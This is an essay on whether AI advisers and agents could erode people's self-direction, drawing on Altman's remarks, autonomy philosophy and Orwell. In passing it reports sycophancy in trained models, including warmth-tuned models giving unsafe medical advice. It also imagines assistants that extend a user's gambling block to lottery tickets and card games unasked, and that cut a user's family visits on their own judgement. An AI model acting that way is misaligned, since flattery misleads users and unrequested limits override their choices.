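# Whether AI guidance could infantilise humanity and erode people's capacity to direct their own lives

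## AI advice and the argument that it will make people helpless

People ask AI systems what to believe, how to word a message to a landlord or an ex-husband, and whether to take a job. One argument is that as the advice gets better, people will stop deciding for themselves, lose the ability to do so, and end up like well-kept children. This is called infantilisation, which means putting or keeping someone in a child's position, where another person or system judges what is good for them and they cannot judge it themselves. The argument combines a forecast about behaviour with a claim about what makes a life go well, but it does not specify what would cause the harm. If good advice by itself makes people dependent, every improvement in AI makes the problem worse, but better advice need not make people more helpless if the cause is how companies build and sell it or how people use it.

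Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised this worry on 22 July 2025, when an audience member at a banking conference asked what kept him up at night. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he describes young people who say "I can't make any decision in my life" without telling ChatGPT everything that is going on, and who plan to do "whatever it says". He calls this "a really common thing" among the young and says it feels really bad to him. He adds that it would still feel bad if ChatGPT gave far better advice than any human therapist, because he sees a danger in people "collectively deciding" to live as an AI tells them. He gives no figures but says OpenAI is studying the matter. In May, Fortune (2025) had quoted him as saying that young people "don't really make life decisions"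 without asking ChatGPT what they should do.

His longer-term example was a President of the United States who cannot do better than follow the recommendations of a future "ChatGPT-7", but cannot understand them either. He imagined himself handing over the running of OpenAI in the same way. He said each handover "might be the right decision in any individual case", but society as a whole would have handed much of its decision-making to a system that nobody fully understands. This could happen even if the system were not malicious and its advice were good.

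### What an AI adviser is

An AI adviser is a general-purpose AI system that people ask what to believe, value or do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such systems. They first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which gives it a broad base of information. They then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct, because a computer can check it. For much else, developers use human feedback, in which people indicate which outputs they prefer and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. Finally, developers add a chat window, web access and other software to turn the model into a product.

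A computer cannot check whether someone ought to forgive her sister, so training for that kind of advice has to rely on what people like, which is an imperfect guide to what helps them. Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose systems often show sycophancy, sacrificing accuracy to match a user's stated preferences. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect their users over time, cites a comparison in which several models gave more sycophantic advice than human advisers did. If users also like being told what to do, training on their approval will make models do that more, whether or not it helps them.

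Advice is one of several ways a system can affect a choice. Suppose a woman asks whether she should leave a secure job for one in another city. If the system sets out some considerations and recommends that she go, it is giving guidance, which she is free to reject. If she accepts the recommendation because the system gave it, without weighing the reasons, she defers. If she lets the system make the decision, or has it send her letter of resignation, she delegates. Manipulation would bypass her judgement, for instance by playing on her fear of loneliness to keep her talking. Coercion would leave her judgement intact but restrict her options, for instance if her employer made following the system's recommendations a condition of work. The infantilisation argument is mainly about guidance, which makes it unusual among worries about AI, because the woman is neither tricked nor threatened and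 could refuse at every step. People do sometimes refuse, as in an experiment mentioned in *Tailored to you*, where participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

A very large number of people could take such advice. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The number who bring personal decisions to OpenAI's systems is lower, perhaps much lower, because the total includes people who use them only for tasks such as writing spreadsheet formulas or making pictures. But *Tailored to you* cites a further study in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

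Companies are also extending their AI products from advising users to acting for them. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, which are personal agents, or AI models that can pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened Dots on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. The price had previously been $100. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they compete with Meta's Muse and a similar product from the startup Instinct. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* says that Muse asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, though its default setting prompts the user for only some actions.

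The line between advising and acting is less clear than those permissions suggest. When a Dot has no assigned task, it does research in the background. *OpenAI's Dots explained*, in The Indian Express, reports that in this mode it can read but cannot send messages or change anything. Formally this is still guidance, but OpenAI also promotes Dots as presenting their work "sometimes before you even think to ask". Someone who consults a chatbot has at least noticed that there is a decision to make and framed the question. An agent that both raises and answers the question can take over that first step too, without ever acting on its own.

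### The argument in five premises

*AI, Autonomy, and the Risks of Infantilization* (Frank, 2023) illustrates the worry with an imagined friend who cannot choose a lunch place, a haircut, a career or a candidate without first checking with a partner. Frank, a professor of education, argues that most people would suspect something was wrong with the relationship even if the partner's decisions were good, because acting on one's own best judgement is a foundation of self-respect. He takes his standard from Immanuel Kant, who defined enlightenment as a coming to maturity. On Frank's reading, a mature person may listen to others and remain humble about what they know, but has learned to trust their own thinking.

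Altman and Frank each hold parts of a longer argument. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Capability: AI advisers come to judge better than people do on most decisions.
2. Deference: people therefore let advisers settle most of their decisions.
3. Decline: people who stop deciding lose, or never gain, the ability to direct their own lives.
4. Spread: these losses add up across society and across generations until they are hard to reverse.
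5. Value: this would be a grave loss even if the advice were good.

The first four premises form a causal chain, so the forecast no longer follows if any one of them is false. The fifth is the reason to mind if the forecast comes true. It is independent of the others, so a person could accept the whole chain without alarm, or think the loss would be terrible but doubt that it will happen. The evidence is also stronger for some parts of the chain than for others. Bengio and colleagues observe that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI, which makes premise 3 hard to measure, and they call the society-wide effects in premise 4 "highly speculative" at present.

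The argument depends heavily on the "therefore" in premise 2, which Altman supports with an example from chess. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a human and a machine playing together were for a time stronger than either alone. Then the machines improved until, in his words, the human "only made it worse". If advice about living went the same way, overruling the adviser would on average be a mistake, and deference would be the sensible policy. Frank explains deference differently, using the example of someone who no longer walks into a café that looks interesting, but checks and rechecks the ratings on a phone. Ratings apps are not especially wise, but they are always to hand and feed a wish to find the best option every time, which Frank thinks wears away people's trust in themselves. His explanation could therefore apply even to a mediocre adviser,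 while Altman's relies on the adviser being superior.

### Whether AI advice is better than people's own judgement

In premise 1, capability means how much better the advice is than the person's own judgement, and for how many kinds of decision. Medicine offers some of the best evidence. On 22 October 2026, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced the results of a study published in the journal *Science*. An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the main test works. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system being tested decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and releases information only on request.

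Microsoft's MAI-DxO system coordinates several AI agents that work through a case together like a panel of doctors. It correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of the cases, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult reference material, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more ordinary emergency-department cases, it scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians scored 46.8 per cent.

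The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage. Hard cases usually go to specialists or teams, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the study compared the system with neither. A simulated patient with a complete file is also easier to question than a frightened person who forgets when the pain began. The same report includes a result that matters more for advice in general: OpenAI's GPT-5, with a short prompt and none of Microsoft's coordinating software, diagnosed 78.9 per cent of the hard cases. Most of the ability therefore lay in a general-purpose model, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. Premise 1 requires only that an adviser do better than the patient's own guess, even if it does no better than a doctor, and for diagnosis it almost certainly does.

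This is far from settling premise 2, as Altman's own remarks show. He told the bankers that ChatGPT was already a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world, but said in the same answer that he did not want to entrust his medical fate to it "with no human doctor in the loop".

Diagnosis suits this kind of test because every case has an answer that graders can check responses against. Errands can be tested in a similar way. Forlini reports that OpenAI measures its agents on an evaluation called LifeVal, whose tasks include booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists. LifeVal measures whether the agents complete these tasks, not whether users' lives go better.

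The woman with the job offer might have to leave behind a mother whose health is failing. In that case, much of what she needs to know is factual, such as rents, the new employer's finances and the usual course of her mother's illness. An AI adviser may well do better on these questions than she could alone. But the facts can't settle how much a career should count against a parent's last years, and another daughter with the same facts could choose the opposite and also be right. Hindsight won't settle it either, because she will live only one of the two lives. If she is content five years later, the choice may have been a good one, or she may have made her peace with it, or the new life may have changed what she cares about.

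Some advice is still worse than other advice; a system that told her to stake her savings on a lottery would fail by any standard she might hold. But it is hard to show by any measure that an adviser judges such questions better than the person who has to live with the result. Her approval straight after the conversation is the easiest measure to collect, but flattery inflates it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Income or physical health would be easy to measure, but using either to judge the advice would assume a ranking of her aims, which is what she is trying to work out.

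A better candidate is endorsement on reflection, the approval she would still give after thinking the matter over with good information. It uses her own aims as the standard and filters out most flattery, but it is slow to collect. If the same system supplied the information and talked her through the reflection, that system also partly produced her approval.

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that people are easy to outdo here, because they often misjudge what they will later be glad of. A system with years of someone's messages might predict it better than they can, and AI has exceeded so many expectations that it would be rash to rule this out. Success at diagnosis is weak evidence for it, however, because that success was measured against checkable answers, which these questions lack. Premise 1 is well supported for questions with checkable answers and for the factual side of most others.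 That may already cover most decisions by number, since most are small, such as which route to take, which phone tariff to choose or whether a rash needs a doctor. But the young people in Altman's account also bring ChatGPT their friendships and life plans, and the evidence that it judges these better than they do is much thinner.

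## What self-direction is, and which kinds of reliance reduce it

Premise 3 of the infantilisation argument is that people who stop deciding lose, or never gain, the ability to direct their own lives. Hardly anyone today can set a broken bone or grow enough food for the winter, and people live well as adults without these abilities. The premise is worth testing only if the ability to direct one's life differs from the many abilities that people can give up with little harm.

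### The parts of self-direction

Philosophers usually discuss self-direction under the name of personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual conditions for it into competency conditions, which cover capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which require that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own. The woman weighing a job in another city is competent if she can work out what the move would mean and act on her conclusion. Her choice is authentic if the ambition or loyalty behind it is her own and not the result of manipulation. Some philosophers add a third condition, that the person has real options. If the woman's visa ties her to her present employer, she has no choice to make, however clearly she thinks.

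Authenticity is the hardest of these to define, because nobody invents her desires from nothing. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own when she identifies with it wholeheartedly. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes doesn't identify with her craving. But a hypnotist could implant both a desire and wholehearted approval of it, and asking whether the person approves of her own approval only starts a regress. John Christman therefore looks at the desire's history. On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it.

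Christman's test is unusually practical to apply to AI advice because conversations with a chatbot leave a written record. If the woman has come to want the move over months of chats, she can reread them. She may find that the system asked good questions and that she had wanted to move from the start, or that she mentioned moving once, on a bad day, and the system raised it every week afterwards. The second discovery might not change her mind, but if it made the wish feel foreign to her, the wish would fail the test.

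Self-direction also varies by area and by degree. An addicted smoker may be unable to control her smoking and still run the rest of her life well. Diana Meyers distinguishes the ability to decide in particular situations from the ability to decide large matters, such as whether to pursue a career or become a mother. Frank's imagined friend, who cannot choose a lunch place without checking with a partner, lacks the first ability. The young people Altman described might choose lunch without help but hand over the large decisions, which seems worse.

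The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. Most adults have basic autonomy, and AI advice would have to push them below that level to make them resemble children. Self-direction also doesn't require people to deliberate about everything. Sarah Buss points out that acting on a whim can express what someone cares about better than a carefully scrutinised choice.

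The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie argues that autonomy has three related but distinct dimensions. Penczek (2024), in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie*, sets out the seven conditions that her theory groups under these dimensions.

| Dimension | Conditions | How the woman with the job offer could lack it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-determination | Basic freedoms; access to worthwhile opportunities | Her visa ties her to her present employer |
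| Self-governance | An authentic sense of who she is and what she values; the skills to live by it | She wants the job only because someone manipulated her, or she cannot work out what the move would mean |
| Self-authorization | Answering for her own reasons; self-respect and self-trust; recognition from others as someone who decides for herself | She could judge well, but assumes that her view doesn't count until a chatbot has confirmed it |

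A person can have the skills and options to direct her own life and still lack self-authorization. Paul Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a physician she trusts, treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability. Her reasoning stays intact, but she comes to believe that she is not fit to act on it. An adviser that is always available and usually right might have a milder effect of this kind on people, even if no one belittles them.

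Self-trust can also be too high, as it is in a brash teenager, and Carolyn McLeod holds that autonomy requires justified self-trust. If the woman trusts her own guesses about a rash less after learning how well AI systems diagnose, she has become better informed. She starts to lose autonomy when she also stops trusting herself on matters where her judgement is as good as the system's. A person who doesn't dare use her judgement is not much better off than one who has none, so self-trust can count as part of competence. Self-direction then has three parts: aims of one's own, competence to judge and act, and real options.

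*The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) sets out self-determination theory, a psychological theory on which people have innate needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, or connection with others, and these needs must be met for psychological growth and well-being. *Self-Determination Theory* (Ryan and Deci, 2022) describes the large body of research behind it. Autonomy here means volition, the sense of acting willingly and owning what one does. This is different from acting alone, so someone can be autonomous while gladly following a friend's advice, and may lack autonomy if she copes alone because nobody will help her.

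Much of what researchers measure using this theory is how people feel. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that chatbots supported all three needs, and that people used them to think through ethical dilemmas and moments of existential uncertainty. But users' competence often came from the conversation with the AI rather than from professional or contextual expertise. The study concluded that AI gives people a sense of exploring for themselves while constraining the conditions under which they do it. A person's report that she feels in charge is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence that she is.

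### Whether relying on others counts against self-direction

Philosophers disagree about how much self-direction depends on what goes on inside a person's head. On procedural accounts, a choice is a person's own, whatever she chose, if she reflected in the right way and nobody manipulated her. Marilyn Friedman accepts that on such an account a woman can autonomously choose a subservient role if it reflects what she most deeply cares about, though Friedman regards her as less autonomous than a woman who rejects such roles. The procedural view is appealing because it protects people from others who would overrule their choices merely out of disapproval.

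Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife is a problem for Frankfurt's account. She wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She has few aims of her own, and when she does form one she counts it as less important than his. She is entirely content with this, so on Frankfurt's account she seems to be autonomous. Many philosophers find that hard to believe. It is no easier to believe of someone who defers to a chatbot in the same way, as some of the young people Altman describes nearly do.

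Relational accounts grew out of feminist criticism of the ideal of the self-made man. Their more modest claim is that people learn to direct their lives from parents, teachers and friends, and that bad relationships can stunt this ability. Defenders of procedural accounts can accept this. The more ambitious claim is that a person's relationships and circumstances are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana argues that someone who lacks practical control over the main matters of her life is not autonomous, however carefully she has reflected and however content she is. Critics reply that this view invites paternalism, and that it is disrespectful to tell a clear-headed woman who endorses her way of life that she does not govern it.

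Neither side holds that relying on an AI adviser is a loss in itself. They disagree about the person who calmly decides to let an adviser run everything. On a purely procedural account, she is still directing her life because she reflected before handing it over, and being looked after does not make her like a child if she chose it. Oshana would say that she has given up her autonomy, even if she did so autonomously. A purely procedural account is therefore not enough for anyone who thinks infantilisation would be a loss of self-direction even if everyone had freely agreed to it.

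Mackenzie's scheme lets us describe such a person without first settling the dispute. The person may have reflected well and still lack control over her affairs, or the confidence to take it back. The scheme does not specify how much of each dimension is enough.

It is less clear whether an AI system can help people become self-directing in the way a good teacher or friend does. Bengio and colleagues note that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence, but find the role of AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional engagement) more ambiguous. Researchers still dispute whether people's ties to these chatbots are genuine relationships. That dispute may not matter much to whether the chatbots can strengthen autonomy. If talking to one for a month leads a shy person to start speaking up at work, it has helped, even if the two never had a genuine relationship.

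### Six conditions that are easy to confuse

Writers on AI often conflate several conditions that affect self-direction very differently. Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice. A woman who can no longer use a clutch after twenty years of driving automatic cars has lost a skill, but she still decides where to drive as freely as before. A man who copies his accountant's figure onto his tax return without following the calculation is deferring. He could have followed it with an hour's effort, so he has not necessarily lost any skill.

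Dependence means being unable, or feeling unable, to manage a kind of decision without the adviser. For example, a graduate is dependent if she writes emails as well as ever but cannot bring herself to send one until a chatbot has read it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who regularly use chatbots what they understand by AI dependence. Respondents described a combination of constant use, wanting efficiency and handing over tasks, and also reported fading abilities and feelings of inadequacy.

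In the same study, 74 participants agreed that they were dependent themselves. The sample came from a newsletter for interns and an online research panel, so the figure doesn't show how common dependence is among young people in general. These participants' scores on existing questionnaires, which mostly derive from clinical work on addiction, did not indicate dependence. People can apparently feel unable to do without a chatbot while showing few of the usual signs of addiction.

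Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person's choices for her own good. Whether an act is paternalistic therefore depends on its motive. A doctor who hides a diagnosis is acting paternalistically if he does it to spare the patient distress, but not if he does it to cover up a mistake. An AI adviser would be paternalistic if it left the distant job out of the woman's search results because it had calculated that she would be happier near her mother.

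Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. A feudal lord might leave a serf in peace for years, and the serf might be fond of him, but the serf would still keep his home and work only as long as the lord allowed it.

Infantilisation combines paternalism with dependence. A healthy man of forty is infantilised if his parents hold his bank card, choose his clothes and answer for him at the doctor's, and after twenty years of this he can no longer manage these things himself. Neither paternalism nor dependence is enough on its own. A patient who discovers that her doctor lied to protect her can still be furious and find another doctor, and a man who cannot do his own taxes can still decide what to do with his money.

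One of these conditions can lead to another, however. *Safeguarding Vulnerable Autonomy?*, on the legal protection of vulnerable adults, observes that overly paternalistic treatment can make people mistrust their own decisions, though the effect depends on the person. People are also more willing to be paternalistic towards someone who seems unable to decide, as they are with young children. The man of forty may have only been hesitant at first, then trusted himself less as his parents made more decisions for him, which gave them more reason to continue.

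### Hard cases

A sailor who used to navigate by the stars now uses GPS and has forgotten how to use a sextant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same example to argue that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. The sailor still chooses the harbour, can tell that the GPS works because she arrives, and can buy another device if it breaks. She is more likely than before to get lost if the satellites fail, which is a good reason to keep a paper chart on board, but she has lost none of her self-direction.

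A patient with pneumonia takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes but could not say why it is the right one. She is deferring to the doctor, but the aim of getting well is her own, and she can judge the doctor by the doctor's training, by whether she recovers and by what a second doctor thinks. Self-direction can hardly require more than this, because then almost nobody who takes medicine would have it.

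The case changes if she has advanced cancer and must choose between another round of chemotherapy and spending the spring at home. The doctor knows more than she does about her chances, but not about how much the spring matters to her. If she defers on that as well, she lets the doctor partly choose her aims for her. She can avoid this without deciding alone. *Beyond individualism*, on autonomy in clinical practice and research, describes people as forming their life plans through their relationships, and *Shared decision making in mental health* also holds that people exercise autonomy through their ties to others. Her doctor may help her work out what she hopes for by asking her about it.

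Sometimes people want an adviser to overrule them. A gambler might ask an assistant with access to his bank account to refuse any transfer to a betting site, even if he begs. When he later begs and it refuses, it is enforcing a rule he set for an aim he chose. The refusal still looks like paternalism, because it overrides his will at that moment for his own good. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, finds nothing in the main conceptions of autonomy that stops people from taking on binding obligations after critical reflection. The gambler has lost one option and gained control in an area where he had little. He would lose more if he could not lift the block when calm, say with two days' notice, or if the assistant extended it, unasked, to lottery tickets and then to card games with his brother.

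A thirty-year-old woman who enters a convent gives up far more than the gambler does. She vows to obey her prioress about where she lives, what work she does and what she reads. Andrea Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate position. One is willing to hear criticism of it and respond, even if no critic ever persuades her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as self-governing. By this standard, a nun who is willing to answer criticism of her vows still directs her life.

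Oshana's account is less favourable to the nun, because someone else controls so much of her day. But Oshana's own example is a woman under the Taliban who cannot travel without a male relative and faces harsh punishment for any show of independence. A large difference is that the nun can leave. She has given up many options but could recover a good number of them, and her aims and competence are still her own. If the order kept her passport, or if after thirty years she could no longer imagine a reason to go, Oshana's description would begin to fit her too.

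A man with an intellectual disability wants to move out of his parents' house. His supporter goes through the tenancy agreement with him in plain language, reminds him how much he disliked living on a busy road, and visits the flat with him. He depends on her because he could not manage the decision alone, but this does not reduce his self-direction. The aim is his, he can judge the flat with her help, and he has an option he would otherwise lack. Taking the supporter away to make him more independent would leave him with less control over his life.

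*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) found a similar confusion in research on technology for disabled people's social lives. The 90 papers it analysed often used "autonomy" to mean doing things alone rather than acting on one's own values. It proposes replacing the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?", and reserves "dependence" for reliance on terms that someone else imposes.

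Good support also has risks. Jang and colleagues cite research in which personal assistants gave people with intellectual disabilities a sense of belonging but also left them vulnerable to the assistants' schedules and attitudes. If the man's supporter begins to favour the flat that is easier for her to visit, her aims start to replace his, and he needs some way to notice this and find someone else.

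Letting an AI system choose a spouse is harder to judge. A man gives a system ten years of his messages and tells it to choose him a wife. The woman it picks agrees to marry him, and five years later he is happy. His happiness does not settle whether he lost anything, because people can adjust their wants to fit what they have, like the fox in Jon Elster's retelling of the fable, which decides that it never wanted the grapes it cannot reach. If the system had only introduced the couple and left the decision to him, it would have replaced a means of meeting someone, as a matchmaker or a friend's dinner party does. A traveller can know that she wants to reach Lisbon before she knows the route, but people often discover what they want from a marriage partly by choosing whom to marry. The choice also shapes many later aims, such as whether to have children. So by letting the system choose, he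 handed over part of the choice of his aims, though only once.

What he has lost also depends on how the choice fits his life. Penczek argues that, for judging single decisions, Mackenzie's theory must also require that the decision cohere with the person's sense of who he is. The marriage may meet that condition even though he did not choose it. It is less clear whether the marriage passes Christman's test, because that depends on how he would react to learning why the system picked his wife. He would probably be pleased to learn that it picked her because they laugh at the same things, but he might see the past five years differently if he learned that it picked her because users with that kind of spouse seldom cancel their subscriptions. His competence is probably intact, unless he has since relied on the system to tell him what to say to her.

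### A test for reliance

These cases suggest a test. Relying on an adviser threatens a person's self-direction when the adviser comes to choose her aims, or when she loses the ability to judge the adviser and leave it. The threat is much smaller when the adviser only supplies a means to an aim she already has. The sailor and the patient with pneumonia pass easily. The gambler passes as long as he can lift the block, and the nun as long as she can leave. The man who let a system find him a wife fails on only one decision, but a very important one.

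A person can leave one adviser for another instead of managing alone. The man looking for a flat may always need a supporter, but he is safe enough if he can change supporters. The right to say no is not enough either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final choice over whether to use what an AI has made does not give someone control over the action that follows. It also matters whether users can revise a direction they gave earlier. The woman with the job offer might approve every email that an agent drafts to the employer and find after three weeks that she has, in effect, accepted the job.

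The line between means and aims is not always sharp. Suppose she asks an assistant to help her save money, and it cuts her train journeys to see her mother because they are her largest optional expense. The assistant chose a means to the aim she set, but that choice puts saving ahead of seeing her mother, which she never did. No rule will catch every case like this. She is protected because she notices the cut, minds it, and tells the assistant to put the journeys back.

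That kind of noticing is harder to do without than the sailor's skill with a sextant. The sailor can check her GPS against the coastline without knowing the stars, but the woman has to assess advice about her life with the same judgement she would use if she had no adviser. If that judgement weakens, she becomes worse both at deciding for herself and at recognising bad advice. A finding that people spell or calculate worse after a year of using AI would therefore be weak evidence for premise 3, much weaker than a finding that they had become worse at spotting advice that doesn't suit them.

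## Orwell's two warnings, and the older fear of a kind guardian

People who dislike the idea of a chatbot running someone's life often call it Orwellian. They usually have in mind George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a novel about a police state whose rulers use technology to break people's will. An argument Orwell published in a 1937 book fits AI advice much better. It describes machines that make people soft and helpless by working well, without anyone meaning harm. If this argument is right, a well-meaning owner would make little difference, whereas the novel suggests that the main concern is who controls the AI.

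### Surveillance and Newspeak

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a single Party rules Oceania, a superstate that includes Britain. Winston Smith, who works for the Party, has a telescreen in his flat that shows broadcasts and also picks up his image and voice. He can dim it but cannot switch it off. He never knows when the Thought Police are watching, so he behaves as though they always are. This is an unusually pure form of domination, because the Party's power shapes his life even on days when nobody uses it.

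Taylor (2022), in *George Orwell's idea of technology*, points out that telescreen surveillance would need an enormous staff. Voices from the telescreens scold people by name, and Oceania doesn't seem to have computers, so nearly half the population would have to watch the other half. AI removes that obstacle, since software can go through everyone's messages at once. A woman who asks a chatbot about her marriage may tell it more than a telescreen would have picked up. But she went to the chatbot for help, whereas Winston writes his diary in an alcove to stay out of the telescreen's sight.

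The Party also has Newspeak, a version of English that it cuts down further every year. In the novel's appendix, *The Principles of Newspeak*, Orwell explains that the language is meant to make disloyal thoughts impossible, "at least so far as thought is dependent on words". The word "free" survives only in sentences such as "This dog is free from lice". Someone who grows up speaking only Newspeak can say "All mans are equal", but will take it to mean that everyone is the same size and strength, which is plainly false. He can also call the Party's leader "ungood", but he won't have the words to argue for it.

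A chatbot does nearly the reverse of Newspeak, since anyone can ask one what political equality means and get an explanation that includes the main objections to it. But Orwell's remark about Newspeak's tiny vocabulary still applies: "the smaller the area of choice, the smaller the temptation to take thought". Someone who asks what to do and gets one fluent recommendation also has a small area of choice, because nothing prompts her to think about the alternatives, even though she has the words for them.

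The Party's control of information in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is partly relevant to AI. One ministry runs all news, education and entertainment, and clerks such as Winston rewrite old newspapers to match the current line. If most people asked all their questions of one or two AI systems, the owners of those systems would have a similar opportunity to change what people are told. For now, users can compare rival chatbots and look things up elsewhere.

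The terror that is central to the novel doesn't carry over to AI guidance. O'Brien, a senior Party member, tortures Winston and asks him why the Party wants power. Winston, expecting to hear that the Party is "the eternal guardian of the weak", suggests that it rules people for their own good. O'Brien calls this stupid and increases the pain. He explains that the Party wants power for its own sake, and that obedience is not enough because a man who obeys without suffering may only be doing what he wants. By that standard, the young people Altman described, who willingly do whatever ChatGPT tells them, would not satisfy the Party. Infantilisation is much closer to Winston's idea of ruling people for their own good.

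Quillette's *Reading Orwell in the Age of AI* finds a similar mismatch in Orwell's prediction about machine-written books. In a 1946 essay, he guessed that a totalitarian state might one day produce books by machinery, with bureaucrats planning each one and passing it down an assembly line. Machine-written text did arrive, but mostly because people wanted it, which Quillette calls "a choice".

In an October 1949 letter to George Orwell, reprinted in Open Culture's *Aldous Huxley to George Orwell* (2025), Aldous Huxley praised *Nineteen Eighty-Four* but doubted that governments could rule by brutality indefinitely. He expected rulers to discover that conditioning infants and hypnotising people with drugs worked better than clubs and prisons, and that they could enjoy their power just as much by "suggesting people into loving their servitude". His own *Brave New World* (1932) depicts such a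 state, where casual sex and a drug called soma keep citizens content.

Huxley's citizens are willing, which makes them more like people who consult a chatbot. But his rulers still deliberately use comfort to control them. Orwell's earlier argument reaches much the same conclusion without assuming any rulers.

### The case against the machine

*The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937) is partly a report on poverty in the north of England and partly an argument about why socialism, which Orwell supported, put so many people off. In chapter 12, he blames socialism's association with machines. *George Orwell's Dystopian Socialism* (Farrell, 2023) describes his worry that the prospect of a soft, effortless world would drive people away from the movement. Orwell thought many people felt that "progress" was a swindle but couldn't explain why, so he set out to supply the reasoning.

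Orwell starts from the idea that machines exist to save work. Engineers keep making them safer and easier to handle. Riding a horse well takes more nerve than driving a car well. The first pilots were extraordinarily brave, but engineers were working towards an aeroplane that a baby could manage. He concludes that mechanical progress tends towards a world in which nothing goes wrong.

But people admire courage, strength and generosity, and Orwell argues that these qualities only function in response to danger, pain or difficulty. The novelist H. G. Wells had filled his utopias with brave, strong people who no longer needed courage or strength. Orwell compared this to a stockbroker going to the office in chain mail.

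Orwell doubts that people freed from dull work can simply put their effort into something better. He imagines half a dozen men digging a trench for a water pipe. A machine takes over the digging, so they turn to carpentry, and find that a machine does that too. They could carry on for pleasure, as an insurance clerk might make himself a table in the evenings. But a factory could make him a better table, and making his own takes little skill when the shop sells planed boards and turned legs.

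Orwell doesn't expect many people to persist anyway, because he thinks that once a machine exists, "one is under an obligation to use it", just as people who have a tap don't go to the well. He was forty miles from London and could have walked there in two days with a mule, but he would have found the journey unbearable with a bus passing every ten minutes.

Machines also change what people like. Orwell complains that most English people, offered a shiny imported apple, let the better English ones rot under the trees because they can't taste the difference. Mechanisation spoils their taste, so they want more machine-made goods, which leads to more mechanisation. Inventors also keep inventing out of habit. The end point is "some frightful sub-human depth of softness and helplessness", which nobody intends, just as a man who drinks a bottle of whisky a day doesn't intend to get cirrhosis.

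Wells could imagine progress going wrong through inequality, with one class grabbing the benefits, a problem which sharing them out can fix. Orwell accused him of not daring to think that "the machine itself may be the enemy". People disagree about AI advice in a similar way. Someone who blames the companies selling the advice for people's dependence on it is close to Wells, while Altman, who worries about advice that is good and free of malice, is close to Orwell.

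Orwell probably believed a good part of this argument, though it is hard to tell how much, and he had no wish to scrap the machines. He presents it as the case that opponents of the machine would make, and adds that whether it is sound "hardly matters", because people who feel this way will reject socialism too. Yet he also writes that there is a great deal to be said for their attitude, and advises accepting the machine as one accepts a drug, "grudgingly and suspiciously". In Farrell's reading, Orwell thought machines were indispensable but wanted socialists to act as a permanent opposition to the machine world.

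In the chapter's last exchange, a socialist tells Orwell that nobody seriously wants a harder life. Orwell half agrees, since he would hate to lose his early morning tea. But he says he also doesn't want to drink less, pay his debts or be faithful to his wife, and yet "in another and more permanent sense" he does want these things. Wanting something in this more permanent sense is close to endorsing it on reflection, which developers could adopt as a goal for AI advisers. The distinction also shows why heavy use of a chatbot is poor evidence that people approve of their reliance on it.

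Orwell assumes, however, that what people permanently want is the harder life. A mother who has her evenings free because an AI system plans the family's meals may still be glad of it after thinking it over carefully.

### Checking the forecast

Orwell was right that particular skills would fade, and few people today could drive a horse and cart. People in rich countries do far less physical work than in 1937, when he made his forecast, and many take too little exercise. But he was wrong about hobbies, on which much of his argument depends. He thought it would be absurd to put "silly little difficulties" in one's own way, but people do it constantly and seem to enjoy it. Hundreds of thousands walk to Santiago de Compostela in Spain every year, although they could take a bus. Others bake their own bread or train all winter for a marathon.

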